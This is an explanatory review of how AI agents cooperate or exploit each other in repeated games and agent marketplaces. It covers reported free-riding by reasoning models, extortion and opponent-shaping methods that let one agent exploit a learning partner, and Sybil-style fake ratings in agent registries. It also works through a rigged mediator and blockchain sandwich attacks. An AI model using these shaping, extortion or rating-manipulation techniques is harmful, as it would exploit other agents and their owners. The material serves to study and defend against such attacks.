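|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

The first two rows show large drops, but each compares two separately trained models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only model tested both with and without reasoning, and its drop was small.

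A selfish agent that plays once does best by keeping its points. When the game is repeated, though, groups whose members keep their points earn less. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, and GPT-4o then contributed less and less. With two of each, cooperation began at 57.5% and settled below 50%. An owner who only wants to beat the rest of the group would choose o1, even though groups earn less the more o1 agents they contain.

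### What newer models do

All of those models are now old, and later evidence gives much less support to the idea that reasoning itself causes free-riding. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, two of them both with and without extended thinking. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at nearly the same rate in both modes (39.3% and 39.8%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell from 28.5% to 26.5% with thinking.

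The developer mattered far more. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over time, it fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but rose among Google's Flash models from 8.3% to 56.8%. A company that upgrades its agent to a newer model in the same line could therefore get one that cooperates much more or much less.

The two ends of this range come from different tests. The smaller models played both each other and scripted strategies, while Opus 4.6 and the other frontier models played only scripted strategies and had one trial per combination. But GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time after its opponent had cooperated, so uncooperative opponents cannot explain the gap.

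de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, compared two generations of models over 20 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The newer ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, all reason before answering, and they cooperated 52% to 57% of the time overall. The older Claude 3.5 managed 57% and GPT-4o 43%, so reasoning models as a group had not become less cooperative. They had become more discriminating. They cooperated 91% of the time with generous scripted partners and 18% of the time with extortionate ones. This is not a clean test of reasoning either, because training and scale changed between the generations, and the researchers asked only the newer models to explain every decision during the main runs.

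Instructions may matter too, since the newer models that Tewolde and colleagues told to maximise their own points almost always defected without a mechanism. The choice of game can also reverse how cooperative a model appears. Llama-3.3-70B was the most generous contributor in the study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, but in Affonso's tests it cooperated only 14% of the time after its opponent cooperated, compared with 22% after its opponent defected. An opponent could exploit that pattern by defecting.

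Even the amount of history in the prompt can change how often a model cooperates. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama-4-Scout cooperated 54% of the time in a trust game when it saw one past round and 10% when it saw 80. No single cooperation rate can describe such a model, so anyone who cites one in a safety claim should state the game, prompt and history that produced it.

Averages over a whole game also hide when an attacker would strike. The models that de Melo and colleagues tested knew which round was the last. With generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in that round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Mutual cooperation paid 5 points and exploiting a cooperator paid 7, so a partner who knows that it faces Claude can cooperate for 19 rounds and then defect in the twentieth to gain 2 extra points. A partner who knows that it faces GPT-5.2 should also defect in the last round,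 and perhaps earlier. Gemini 3 always cooperated in the last round with generous partners of good reputation, but Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round of Affonso's ten-round games, so an attacker would have to learn how its target behaves in the specific setting.

### Extortion

A partner that defects in the last round gains from it only once. A partner can also take an unequal share in every round while leaving the victim a reason to keep cooperating, as William Press and Freeman Dyson proved in 2012 for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their extortion strategies cooperate with a probability that depends only on the outcome of the previous round.

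The following example uses the same payoffs as before. The second column shows the probabilities with which the extortioner cooperates. The third column shows the average change in its cooperation from one round to the next, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Mutual defection gives each player a payoff of 1. The last column shows how far the extortioner's payoff exceeds 1, minus three times how far the victim's payoff exceeds 1.

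| Previous round | Chance of cooperating next | Average change in cooperation | Extortioner's surplus − 3 × victim's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 | −0.2 | −2 |
| Victim exploited extortioner | 0.3 | −0.7 | −7 |
| Extortioner exploited victim | 0.5 | +0.5 | +5 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every entry in the third column is one tenth of the entry beside it. Over a long game, the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling, so the changes in the third column must average zero. The last column must then average zero too. If *s*ₑ and *s*ᵥ are the long-run average payoffs of extortioner and victim,

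$$s_e - 1 = 3\,(s_v - 1)$$

The victim's play doesn't enter this argument at all. Whatever the victim does, the extortioner's surplus is three times as large.

If the victim always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates with probability 0.8 after its own cooperation and 0.5 after its own defection. In the long run, it cooperates in an average of 5 rounds out of 7. It therefore averages (5 × 2 + 2 × 3)/7, or about 2.29, and the victim averages (5 × 2)/7, or about 1.43. Their surpluses are 1.29 and 0.43.

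This is also the best the victim can do. To earn more, it would have to raise the extortioner's payoff by three times as much, and no mixture of the game's four outcomes gives the two players that much. If the victim always defects, the extortioner soon stops cooperating for good, and both get 1. An agent that learns by trying small changes and keeping the profitable ones may therefore move towards full cooperation with a partner that is exploiting it.

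A victim can refuse, for instance by playing tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move and ends up in permanent mutual defection with this extortioner. Refusing lowers the victim's payoff by 0.43 a round and the extortioner's by 1.29, so it resembles turning down a bad offer in a bargain. It makes sense if the victim can choose other partners, or if future partners will see that it refused. Two such extortioners also get 1 each when they meet, because each would have to earn three times the other's surplus, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero.

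De Melo and colleagues measured an 18% cooperation rate with extortioners, which suggests that current models mostly refuse to cooperate with them. This is encouraging, but the extortioners followed a fixed script for only 20 rounds. An extortioner that adjusted its terms to the model it was playing might do better.

### Shaping a partner that learns

An extortion strategy works on a learner without being designed around how that learner learns. In opponent shaping, an agent goes further and chooses its actions to influence how another learning agent will change its behaviour. The classic method is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. It is no longer the leading approach, but it shows what later methods had to replace.

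Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents, meaning the numbers that determine how each one plays, and let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner, which researchers call naive, treats θ₂ as fixed and takes a small step in whichever direction raises *V*₁. LOLA assumes that the partner is about to take such a step itself, of size η, and asks how the first agent's choices will alter that step:

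$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \alpha\left[\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \eta\,\left(\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2\right)\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\right]$$

Here α is the agent's own step size. The first term in the brackets is the naive learner's update. In the second term, ∇θ₂*V*₁ measures how much the first agent would gain from each change in its partner's parameters, and the matrix in front of it measures how the first agent's parameters affect the partner's update. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two naive learners reliably end in mutual defection. Two LOLA agents can learn tit-for-tat, because each takes into account that rewarding cooperation teaches the other to cooperate.

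Every derivative in the second term depends on θ₂, and computing the term also requires the partner's payoffs and learning rate. If the agent has any of these wrong, it prepares for a step that its partner won't take. In a market, this information would have to come from the partner's owner, who can gain by lying.

Suppose B reports the parameters of a tit-for-tat player but always defects. A calculates that cooperation is worth 2 a round, so it cooperates. B gets 3 instead of the 2 it would earn from honest cooperation, and A gets 0. The fraud lasts until A compares B's play with the report.

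B can lie less obviously by reporting the extortion strategy above with a learning rate of zero. The second term then vanishes, since A cannot influence an agent that never learns. A's best reply is to cooperate fully, which earns A 1.43 and B 2.29. B profits from appearing unable to learn, even if it can learn and would have settled for equal shares. A can instead estimate θ₂ from B's moves, which makes false reports useless but gives B a reason to play misleadingly while A is estimating.

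LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead, and its second-order derivatives are noisy. It is inconsistent when both agents use it, because each models the other as a naive learner.

Model-free shaping does not need the derivatives. In Chris Lu and colleagues' 2022 method, the agents play many episodes, the partner learns between them, and the shaper optimises its total payoff over the whole series. By trial and error, the shaper finds behaviour that leads the partner to learn something that later increases the shaper's own payoff. Later versions need only a record of past play. This removes the problem of false reports, but a company also cannot protect its agent from shaping by keeping the agent's parameters secret.

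### Shaping used for exploitation

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted model-free shaping to language models. Both agents, the shaper and a naive agent, ran on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and chose each action by producing a single word-like token. Each series consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive agent saw the previous round's moves and updated its parameters after every episode. The shaper also saw a running count of how often each outcome had occurred, and it updated only at the end of the series.

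Two naive agents playing each other learned to defect and earned 1.00 each per round. When a shaper played a naive agent, the shaper earned 3.96 per round and its partner 0.10. Mutual cooperation in this version of the game gives each agent about 3 and mutual defection gives 1, so the shaper came close to exploiting its partner in every round. It cooperated often at first, then cut back to a level that kept its partner cooperating, and finally cut most of its remaining cooperation. Giving a naive agent a similar summary of past play did not produce the effect, so the advantage came from optimising across the partner's updates.

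The researchers then varied how likely the victim was to cooperate at the start, using chances of roughly 75%, 50% and 25%. The victims ended up earning 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 a round, respectively. The researchers conclude that victims that start out more cooperative end worse off, but the uncertainty ranges overlap and all three victims earned almost nothing. The pattern is clearer in Chicken, a game in which two players head for a collision and each wants the other to swerve. The most accommodating victim earned 1.00 and the least accommodating earned 1.05. Starting out more cooperative may make a victim slightly easier to exploit, but even the least cooperative victims were exploited almost as badly.

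Shaping could also produce cooperation. When the researchers changed the shaper's reward so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest payoff, all runs ended in mutual cooperation and the naive partner received 2.86. In Stag Hunt, where both players do best by cooperating but each risks being the only one to cooperate, a shaper raised both agents' payoffs from 1.30 to 3.96. The partner learned in the same way in these games as in the exploitative ones, and whether it did well depended on what the shaper was rewarded for.

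### Shaping that ends in cooperation

Selfish agents can also come to cooperate by putting pressure on each other. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Like language models, sequence models predict what comes next in a series. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against random fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learners had to work out from the moves whom they were facing.

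Agents trained this way came to cooperate with each other under two learning algorithms. They ended in mutual defection when the researchers told them who their opponent was or removed the fixed strategies.

The researchers explain the result with a sequence of separate experiments:

1. They trained an agent only against the fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent during a game and to shift towards the best reply. Its parameters did not change during play, so this adaptation came entirely from reading the history.
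2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, making use of its tendency to adapt.
3. They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within games and then through changes to their parameters.

The last result seems to contradict the calculation that two extortioners get a payoff of only 1 each. The outcomes differ because Press and Dyson's strategies are fixed, while these agents adapt to pressure from each other. When each agent makes cooperation more rewarding than defection for the other, both adapt by cooperating more.

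### Which outcome to expect

In both studies, the adaptation that lets an agent learn to cooperate with its partner also lets a partner exploit it. Making the agent's behavior fixed would remove this danger, but the agent could still do poorly. An agent that always defects gets a payoff of 1 against a cooperative partner that retaliates, and one that always cooperates gets 0 against a defector. The failed variants in the experiment by Weis and colleagues also suggest that agents may never reach cooperation if they don't need to work out whom they face.

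The outcome depends on whether both agents can shape each other. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave only one agent that ability, it took nearly everything. Agents cooperated when Weis and colleagues gave it to both, but the second step of Weis and colleagues' sequence, where only one agent had the ability, also ended in extortion.

Deployed language models look more like the frozen agent in that second step. Developers generally fix a model's parameters at release, after which it adapts only to what it reads in its context. An attacker can play against it thousands of times and keep learning, while the target stays the same until the next version. For the pressure to be balanced, the defender would have to retrain against the attackers it meets about as fast as they improve. In their main text, Weis and colleagues do not report testing the finished cooperators against a new agent trained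 to exploit them, which is the case that matters most for deployment.

Neither study shows what would happen with large models. One used a single two-billion-parameter model restricted to one-token moves, and the other used small networks that don't handle language. Frontier models might recognise a shaper and refuse to deal with it, as they mostly refused the scripted extortioners. Or they might be easier to influence, because a partner that can talk has more ways to apply pressure than one that can only cooperate or defect.

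A simple safeguard would have stopped the worst of these losses. In every version of the Prisoner's Dilemma used here to show extortion or shaping, an agent that always defects gets at least the payoff from mutual defection. An agent could track its average payoff and defect permanently once that average falls clearly below this floor. The shaper's victim, earning 0.10 a round, would have triggered the rule early. The victim in the worked extortion example would never trigger it, because it earns 1.43 a round, well above the floor of 1, and would lose 0.43 a round by defecting permanently.

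## Repetition and reputation when identities can be faked

In repeated interactions, an agent can use a grim trigger, which means defecting permanently against anyone who exploits it. In reputation systems, an exploiter gets a bad record. In both cases, other agents punish an identity, so the exploiter escapes if it can easily get a new one.

People were leaving bad reputations behind online long before AI agents. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells a news report about a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in a support group. When the members found her out, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and after that group banished her, she joined another. An operator can give a software agent a new name with even less effort.

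### What a new name is worth

A marketplace can respond by distrusting newcomers. Suppose that established agents defect against every newcomer for a fixed number of probation rounds, so that the newcomer earns 1 in each. The payoffs are those of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, and each round has a 0.8 chance of being followed by another. An established agent cheats once, returns under a new name, serves its probation and then cooperates like everyone else. Its payoff differs from that of an honest agent only until the probation ends:

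| Length of probation | Cheat and re-enter | Stay honest |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 3 + 0.8 = 3.8 | 2 + 1.6 = 3.6 |
| Two rounds | 3 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 4.44 | 2 + 1.6 + 1.28 = 4.88 |

Probation must last at least two rounds to deter cheating. Even then, it deters much less than the grim trigger does when names are fixed. A defector that can re-enter loses only 1.44 in expected future payoff, however harshly the others treat its old name, compared with 4 under fixed names. A player therefore gains by cheating whenever a single opportunity is worth more than 3.44, compared with 6 when names are fixed.

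Honest newcomers lose as much as returning cheats, because nobody can tell the two apart. Out of the 10 it would earn from a lifetime of cooperation, a newcomer loses 1 in the first round of probation and an expected 0.8 in the second. Its partners lose too, since they get 1 from mutual defection instead of 2 from mutual cooperation.

Friedman and Resnick describe a less wasteful arrangement, in which the newcomer cooperates and the established agent defects. The newcomer gets 0 and its partner gets 3, so their total is 1 less than under mutual cooperation, while mutual defection would make it 2 less. This also punishes a cheat more quickly when it returns as a newcomer. The cheat loses 2 in the next round, which is worth 1.6 today and exceeds the gain of 1 from cheating. One such round is enough, and established agents don't have to defect against newcomers every time.

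In their model, a fraction α of the players leaves after each round and the same number enters. On a scale where universal defection gives 0 and universal cooperation gives 1, the average payoff is

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

With α = 0.2, which corresponds to the 0.8 chance of another round, established agents must exploit newcomers in about 69% of their meetings, and the community loses about 11% of the gains from cooperation.

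Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than one where newcomers owe dues, meaning they accept worse treatment at first. A community could instead trust every newcomer and threaten to end all cooperation after a single defection, but this works only if nobody ever makes a mistake, because one malicious player or one mistyped move ruins cooperation for everybody. Waiving the dues after any round without a defection doesn't help much either, because in a large population somebody defects by accident in almost every round. Removing the loss from dues therefore requires making names harder to replace, since better rules for judging newcomers can't remove it.

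In CoopEval, language models treated strangers better than partners that had just cooperated, so models may not make newcomers earn good treatment unless a designer requires it.

### Cashing in a good record

Friedman and Resnick assume that players don't know when they will leave, and they acknowledge that players who choose when to leave could defect just before they do. An agent's owner can usually choose when the agent leaves. The owner can also build a good record on ordinary sales, then cheat on an order where the gain exceeds the expected future loss. Fixed names would at least limit the owner to one such fraud per agent, but an owner who can easily get a new name can go through probation again and repeat the fraud.

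An owner who doesn't want to wait to build a good record might buy one. Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis on markets in names, in which the chance to sell a name gives the seller a reason to keep behaving well until the sale. The buyer may not behave as well after it.

### Many names at once

An attacker who re-enters uses one name after another, but can do more damage by using many names at once, because fake agents can rate, recommend and vouch for each other. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) named this attack and argued that it is always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic assumptions.

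An agent could test whether two strangers are really two parties by setting them a task that one party could not complete alone, such as solving two hard computational puzzles within a short time. But the puzzles have to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with 1,000 times that participant's computing power can pass as 1,000 participants. The agent also has to test everyone simultaneously. Otherwise, an attacker could pass one test and then reuse the same computers to pass another under a new name, any number of times.

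The agent could instead accept strangers that existing members vouch for. If three members must vouch for each stranger, an attacker that gets three fake identities accepted can use them to admit as many more as it likes. Requiring more members to vouch helps only if the number required stays above the number of identities the attacker can obtain, and it makes entry harder for honest strangers. Douceur adds that the members would all have to run their tests at the same time, or even a weak attacker could show different identities to different groups of members.

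These results about networked computers apply directly to agent marketplaces, where one operator may own a data centre and another only a laptop. Ratings there are a form of vouching.

### Fake ratings in agent registries

The best field evidence comes from Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain so that strangers can find them and decide whether to trust them. One registry gives each agent an identifier, and another collects feedback from clients. The standard went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and soon afterwards on the BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating up to 13 May 2026, about 173,000 agents and 155,000 ratings.

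| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents whose score the flagged reviewers affected | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once theirs is removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of a fake rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

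The feedback registry blocks an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it, but the owner can get around this by opening another account. Reviewers don't need to have bought anything. According to *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for making agents' payments resistant to Sybil attacks, more than 98% of ratings on all three chains contain neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task.

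The registry's summary function averages the ratings, and it places almost no limit on how large a rating can be. If an agent has *n* ratings with mean *m*, one further rating of

$$v^* = (n+1)\,\tau - n\,m$$

moves the mean to any target τ. An owner can use this for false praise and a rival for false accusation. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would take its score to zero.

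Limiting ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 would stop that trick, but an owner could still raise an agent's score cheaply with many fake ratings. If an agent has ten honest ratings of 40, raising its average to 90 takes 50 fake ratings of 100. These cost about 14 cents on Base or $2.75 on Ethereum, plus a small amount to fund new accounts. Using the median instead of the average would make the attack even cheaper, because 11 fake ratings of 100 would outnumber the ten honest ones. Neither method protects a score from an attacker who can outnumber the honest reviewers.

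In practice, many agents have so few ratings that an attacker would need only a few fake ones to outnumber them. *AgentValve* reports that, for tags used as ratings, one top score was enough to raise the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90 on each chain.

These figures show that people can easily manipulate the registry and that many apparently do, but not how much money anyone has lost. A flagged reviewer is not a proven fraud, and 59.2% of the reviewers on BNB Smart Chain is only 45 accounts. Few of the agents were doing business, since only 3% to 15%, depending on the chain, had a valid registration file that declared a service. The standard warns against averaging all the feedback, and buyers are meant to choose whose ratings to count. Xiong and colleagues reply that the services that would rate the reviewers don't exist yet.

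A forum study, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, is slightly more favourable, finding that agents on Ethereum with more on-chain activity had higher adjusted reputation scores. The study notes that this is likely because busier agents have more chances to receive feedback. A high score may therefore show that an agent is active without showing whether it is honest.

False accusations have received less attention than false praise, and their effect depends partly on how easily agents can change names. An honest agent whose score has been ruined can start again under a new name, though it must go through another probation. It could not do this if names were permanent. Honest complaints can also be scarce where false ones are easy to make. eBay users, for example, apparently hesitated to leave negative feedback for fear of getting some in return.

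### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to charge for each identity. In the worked example, a fee above 1.25 deters cheating without any probation. Cheating gains 1, and a cheat has a 0.8 chance of needing a new name for another round, so a fee of 1.25 has an expected cost of 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. A marketplace could pay the fees back to its members, so that little value is lost overall.

A fee high enough to influence rich participants can keep poor ones out. In an example by Friedman and Resnick, players stay for ten rounds on average and gain 1 a round from cooperating, but a fee matters only a hundredth as much to the rich players as to the poor ones. To outweigh a gain of 1 for a rich player, the fee has to exceed 100, so a poor player, who expects to gain 10 in total, will stay away. An AI market could have the same problem if large companies and individuals both run agents in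 it.

A deposit that agents forfeit if they cheat is easier on honest participants, who eventually get it back. But someone must decide who cheated, and that decision can rest on the same false reports as the ratings.

Designers could also make names scarce. Friedman and Resnick propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, which an intermediary issues to each person once per marketplace. The person can stay anonymous thanks to a technique called a blind signature:

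1. The person creates a new pseudonym and scrambles it with a random number.
2. The person sends the scrambled pseudonym to the intermediary, with proof of their real identity.
3. The intermediary checks that this person has not had an identifier before, then signs the scrambled pseudonym without being able to read it.
4. The person removes the scrambling, which leaves a readable pseudonym with a valid signature.

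Other participants can verify the signature, and the intermediary doesn't know which pseudonym belongs to whom, though it could guess from the timing if the person uses the pseudonym immediately. In the model, these identifiers restore full cooperation without dues or fees, because everyone defects against names that lack a certificate. But the intermediary has to be honest about the limit of one per person, because the other participants can't tell if it sells a second certificate to a cheat.

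Step 2 also requires everyone to have a provable real identity. Ford and Strauss suggested "pseudonym parties", in-person events where each attendee receives one online persona, an early form of what is now called proof of personhood. Attendees have to spend time and travel, and the method doesn't fit AI agents well, because one person may have good reasons to run dozens of them. The marketplace would have to limit how many agents each person can run, or attach every agent's record to the person behind it. In the second case, one faulty agent would damage the standing of all that person's other agents, and people with nothing to lose could rent out their personas.

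An agent identifier gives a record something to attach to, but it doesn't by itself stop one owner from having thousands of identifiers. On Ethereum, the top 1% of wallets own 58.5% of the agents registered under ERC-8004, and a single transaction registered 182 agents. Some bulk registration is innocent. One account on Base registered 6,975 identities and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses, as a platform would do for its customers. The identifiers are also transferable tokens, so an owner can sell an agent's identity with its ratings attached.

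The standard also allows for checking an agent's work rather than the agent, for example by having others with money at stake repeat the computation. The agent's name would then matter much less wherever the work can be checked. The standard has a registry for such checks, but Xiong and colleagues found no live deployment of it on any of the three chains.

### Cutting ties with defectors

Agents can also protect themselves by refusing to deal with partners that have cheated them. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a system called RepuNet. After each encounter, an agent writes a short assessment of its partner, with a score from −1 to 1, and decides whether to stay connected. It can also gossip to a third agent, which judges how credible the gossip is before updating its own opinion.

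The researchers ran 20 agents on GPT-4o mini and told half of them to be self-interested and half to be altruistic. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the final cooperation rate was 93% with RepuNet and 9% without it. The instructions were the same in both conditions, so they cannot explain the difference. In an investment game, the rates were 98% and 17%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, removing gossip from RepuNet lowered cooperation only to 90%, but keeping gossip and removing the reputation scores lowered it to 46%. Most of the benefit evidently came from agents' own experience of their partners.

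Reputation did much less for cooperation in CoopEval, where Tewolde reports scores of 0.321 and 0.227. The experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but partner choice may be an important difference. Agents in RepuNet could leave a known defector, while agents in CoopEval could only defect in return, and that defection then appeared on their own records.

RepuNet's agents had fixed names and biographies, and the main experiments did not let a defector return under a new name. Its agents would have to treat such a defector as a stranger. If they trusted strangers, the defector could cheat each of them once per name, and if they refused to deal with strangers, honest newcomers would never get started. Gossip might not help much, because about 90% of it was positive in the one scenario where the researchers measured its tone. A listener also judges gossip partly by the gossiper's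 reputation, which a group of fake agents could build up by praising each other. Rerunning RepuNet with a few fake agents and with defectors who can return under new names would be an inexpensive and informative experiment.

### Similarity in place of a record

Agents that knew they made decisions in the same way might not need each other's histories. Suppose that A and B would both otherwise defect, and A believes that B will match any change in A's plan with probability *b*. A expects a payoff of 2*b* from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate when *b* > 0.5. This argument treats A's choice as evidence about B's, as in evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory the argument fails because A's choice does not cause B's, so a causal reasoner defects even against a near-copy.

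*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested how nine models respond to a reported similarity score. Six always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with the change complete somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached its highest cooperation rate, 70%, at a score of 80%, but never cooperated at 100%. In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited their own payoff and hardly ever the welfare of both players, which fits the argument above better than it fits an explanation based on general kindness.

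Responding to a score this way makes sense only if the score predicts what the partner will do. But most models responded much the same whether the score was said to come from benchmarks of moral judgement, personality and expert knowledge or from random coin tosses and die rolls. Of the five models in this part of the study, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 identified agreement on random numbers as uninformative, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score based on those numbers reached 100%.

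The models were also poor judges of similarity. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, they often gave different answers. When the researchers calculated similarity from those answers, the models almost always defected and earned an average of 1.02. When each model read the other's answers and explanations and judged the similarity itself, the average rose to 1.62. The higher average is better for two honest agents, but it depends on the models overestimating how alike they are. The explanations seem to account for part of the increase, since the average was only 1.41 when the models saw just the answers.

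Similarity scores can be forged, so the researchers warn against using any that can't be verified. Even a verified score isn't enough if the test measures the wrong thing. An attacker could run the same model as its target, score near 100% on a similarity test without forging anything, and then add an instruction to defect before the game begins.

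## Mediators with interests of their own

A marketplace that can't trust its participants' names or records can use a mediator to coordinate them. Mediation worked well in CoopEval, but the mediator there always followed its public table. The marketplace study with optimised attackers also assumes an honest mediator. In deployment, the mediator's owner may earn more by cheating.

A mediator usually has to learn things that participants hide from each other, such as the most a buyer would pay. It often decides whose move takes effect first, and it then recommends an action to each participant or acts for them. A dishonest mediator can sell what it learns, put its own move ahead of someone else's, or give the best recommendation to whoever pays for it. If owners won't publish the parameters that the cooperation method LOLA requires, Sun and colleagues expect a mediator to vouch for them, and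 that mediator could take money to vouch for false parameters.

### A rigged traffic light

Sun and colleagues illustrate bribery with two drivers who reach a junction. Each can go fast, proceed with caution or stop, and A's payoff comes first:

| | B: Fast | B: Caution | B: Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Fast | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 7, 2 |
| A: Caution | 1, 3 | 2.1, 2.1 | 6, 2 |
| A: Stop | 2, 7 | 2, 6 | 4, 4 |

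A traffic light acts as the mediator. It draws one of four pairs of signals, which both drivers can see:

| Signal to A / signal to B | Probability | Payoffs if both obey |
|---|---|---|
| Fast / Stop | 1/3 | 7, 2 |
| Stop / Fast | 1/3 | 2, 7 |
| Caution / Stop | 1/6 | 6, 2 |
| Stop / Caution | 1/6 | 2, 6 |

If both drivers always obey the light, each averages 7/3 + 2/3 + 6/6 + 2/6, or about 4.33. A driver who ignores the light while the other obeys it averages 4.0 by always going fast, 3.68 by always being cautious and 3.0 by always stopping. The signals therefore form a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by choosing one action in advance instead of following the signals.

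This kind of equilibrium assumes that drivers can't change their minds after seeing the signal. When the light shows Caution to A and Stop to B, either driver can gain by going fast if the other obeys. A would get 7 instead of 6, and B would get 3 instead of 2. If both go fast, they both get 0. Sun and colleagues suggest that each driver could commit to destroying more than 1 unit of value if it disobeys, which would remove the gain from going fast.

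That commitment would not stop a bribe. If A pays the mediator to show Fast to A and Stop to B every time, A gets 7 instead of an average of 4.33, so A and the mediator have up to 2.67 per draw to share. B's average falls from 4.33 to 2, but B still does best by stopping because going fast would earn it 0. Since neither driver gains by disobeying the rigged signals, those signals are more stable than the honest ones.

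The mediator can earn more by taking offers from both sides. A driver gets 7 from the best signal and 2 from the worst, so each would pay up to 5 to outbid the other. The mediator then collects nearly 5 per draw and leaves each driver with about 2, less than half of what each got under the honest light.

B can't prove that the mediator rigged any single draw, because an unrigged light also shows B a Stop signal half the time. Ten Stop signals in a row would look suspicious, since an unrigged light has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing them. But if the mediator rigs only one draw in ten, B's share of Stop signals rises from 50% to 55%, and the excess takes about 400 draws to reach two standard deviations. By then, the mediator and A have together gained about 107.

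### Selling a place in the queue

Blockchain users send out signed transactions, and the producer of the next block sees them and decides their order. Sun and colleagues therefore treat the producer as a mediator. The profit a producer can make from this control, called maximal extractable value (MEV), gives the mediator's position a market price.

The best-known abuse is the sandwich attack on automated trading pools. A simple pool holds two tokens, here X and Y, and sets its price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. Let it hold 1,000 of each and charge no fees. A user who sells 100 X raises the pool's X to 1,100, so its Y must fall to 1,000,000/1,100, or 909.1. The user receives the difference, 90.9 Y. An attacker who sees this order coming can trade on both sides of it:

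| Trade | X in pool | Y in pool | Trader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker sells 100 X | 1,100 | 909.1 | 90.9 Y |
| User sells 100 X | 1,200 | 833.3 | 75.8 Y |
| Attacker sells 90.9 Y | 1,082 | 924.2 | 118.0 X |

The user gets 15.2 Y less than expected, a loss of about a sixth, and the attacker ends 18 X ahead.

Users can limit the damage by stating the least they will accept. If this user insists on at least 90 Y, the attacker can sell only about 5.3 X beforehand without making the order fail, and its profit falls to about 1.1 X. But a strict limit also makes the order fail when the price moves for ordinary reasons, and anyone who can read the limit can work out how much to take from the user.

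*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes an attack on 10 May 2025. A user who spent 0.83 ether on a token called RATO received about 157 million tokens instead of 167 million, a loss of 6%. The attacker took in about $128.

Most sandwich attackers are independent traders, called searchers, whose bots look for trades to exploit and bid for a place in the block. Specialised firms called builders assemble the blocks and collect the bids. *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions* (Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.2 million searcher transactions on Ethereum from September 2024 to August 2025. Searchers extracted $168.5 million and paid $101.3 million of it to builders. Sandwiches accounted for $66.5 million of the amount extracted. The rest came from price differences between markets, trades placed right after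 someone else's, and forced sales of borrowers' collateral. The total overstates the harm to users, since trading on price differences also brings prices in different markets closer together.

On average, a searcher paid the builder 95% of what it made from a sandwich attack, so a builder can profit from attacks on users without carrying them out itself. The drivers' bidding war also ended with most of the gain going to the mediator.

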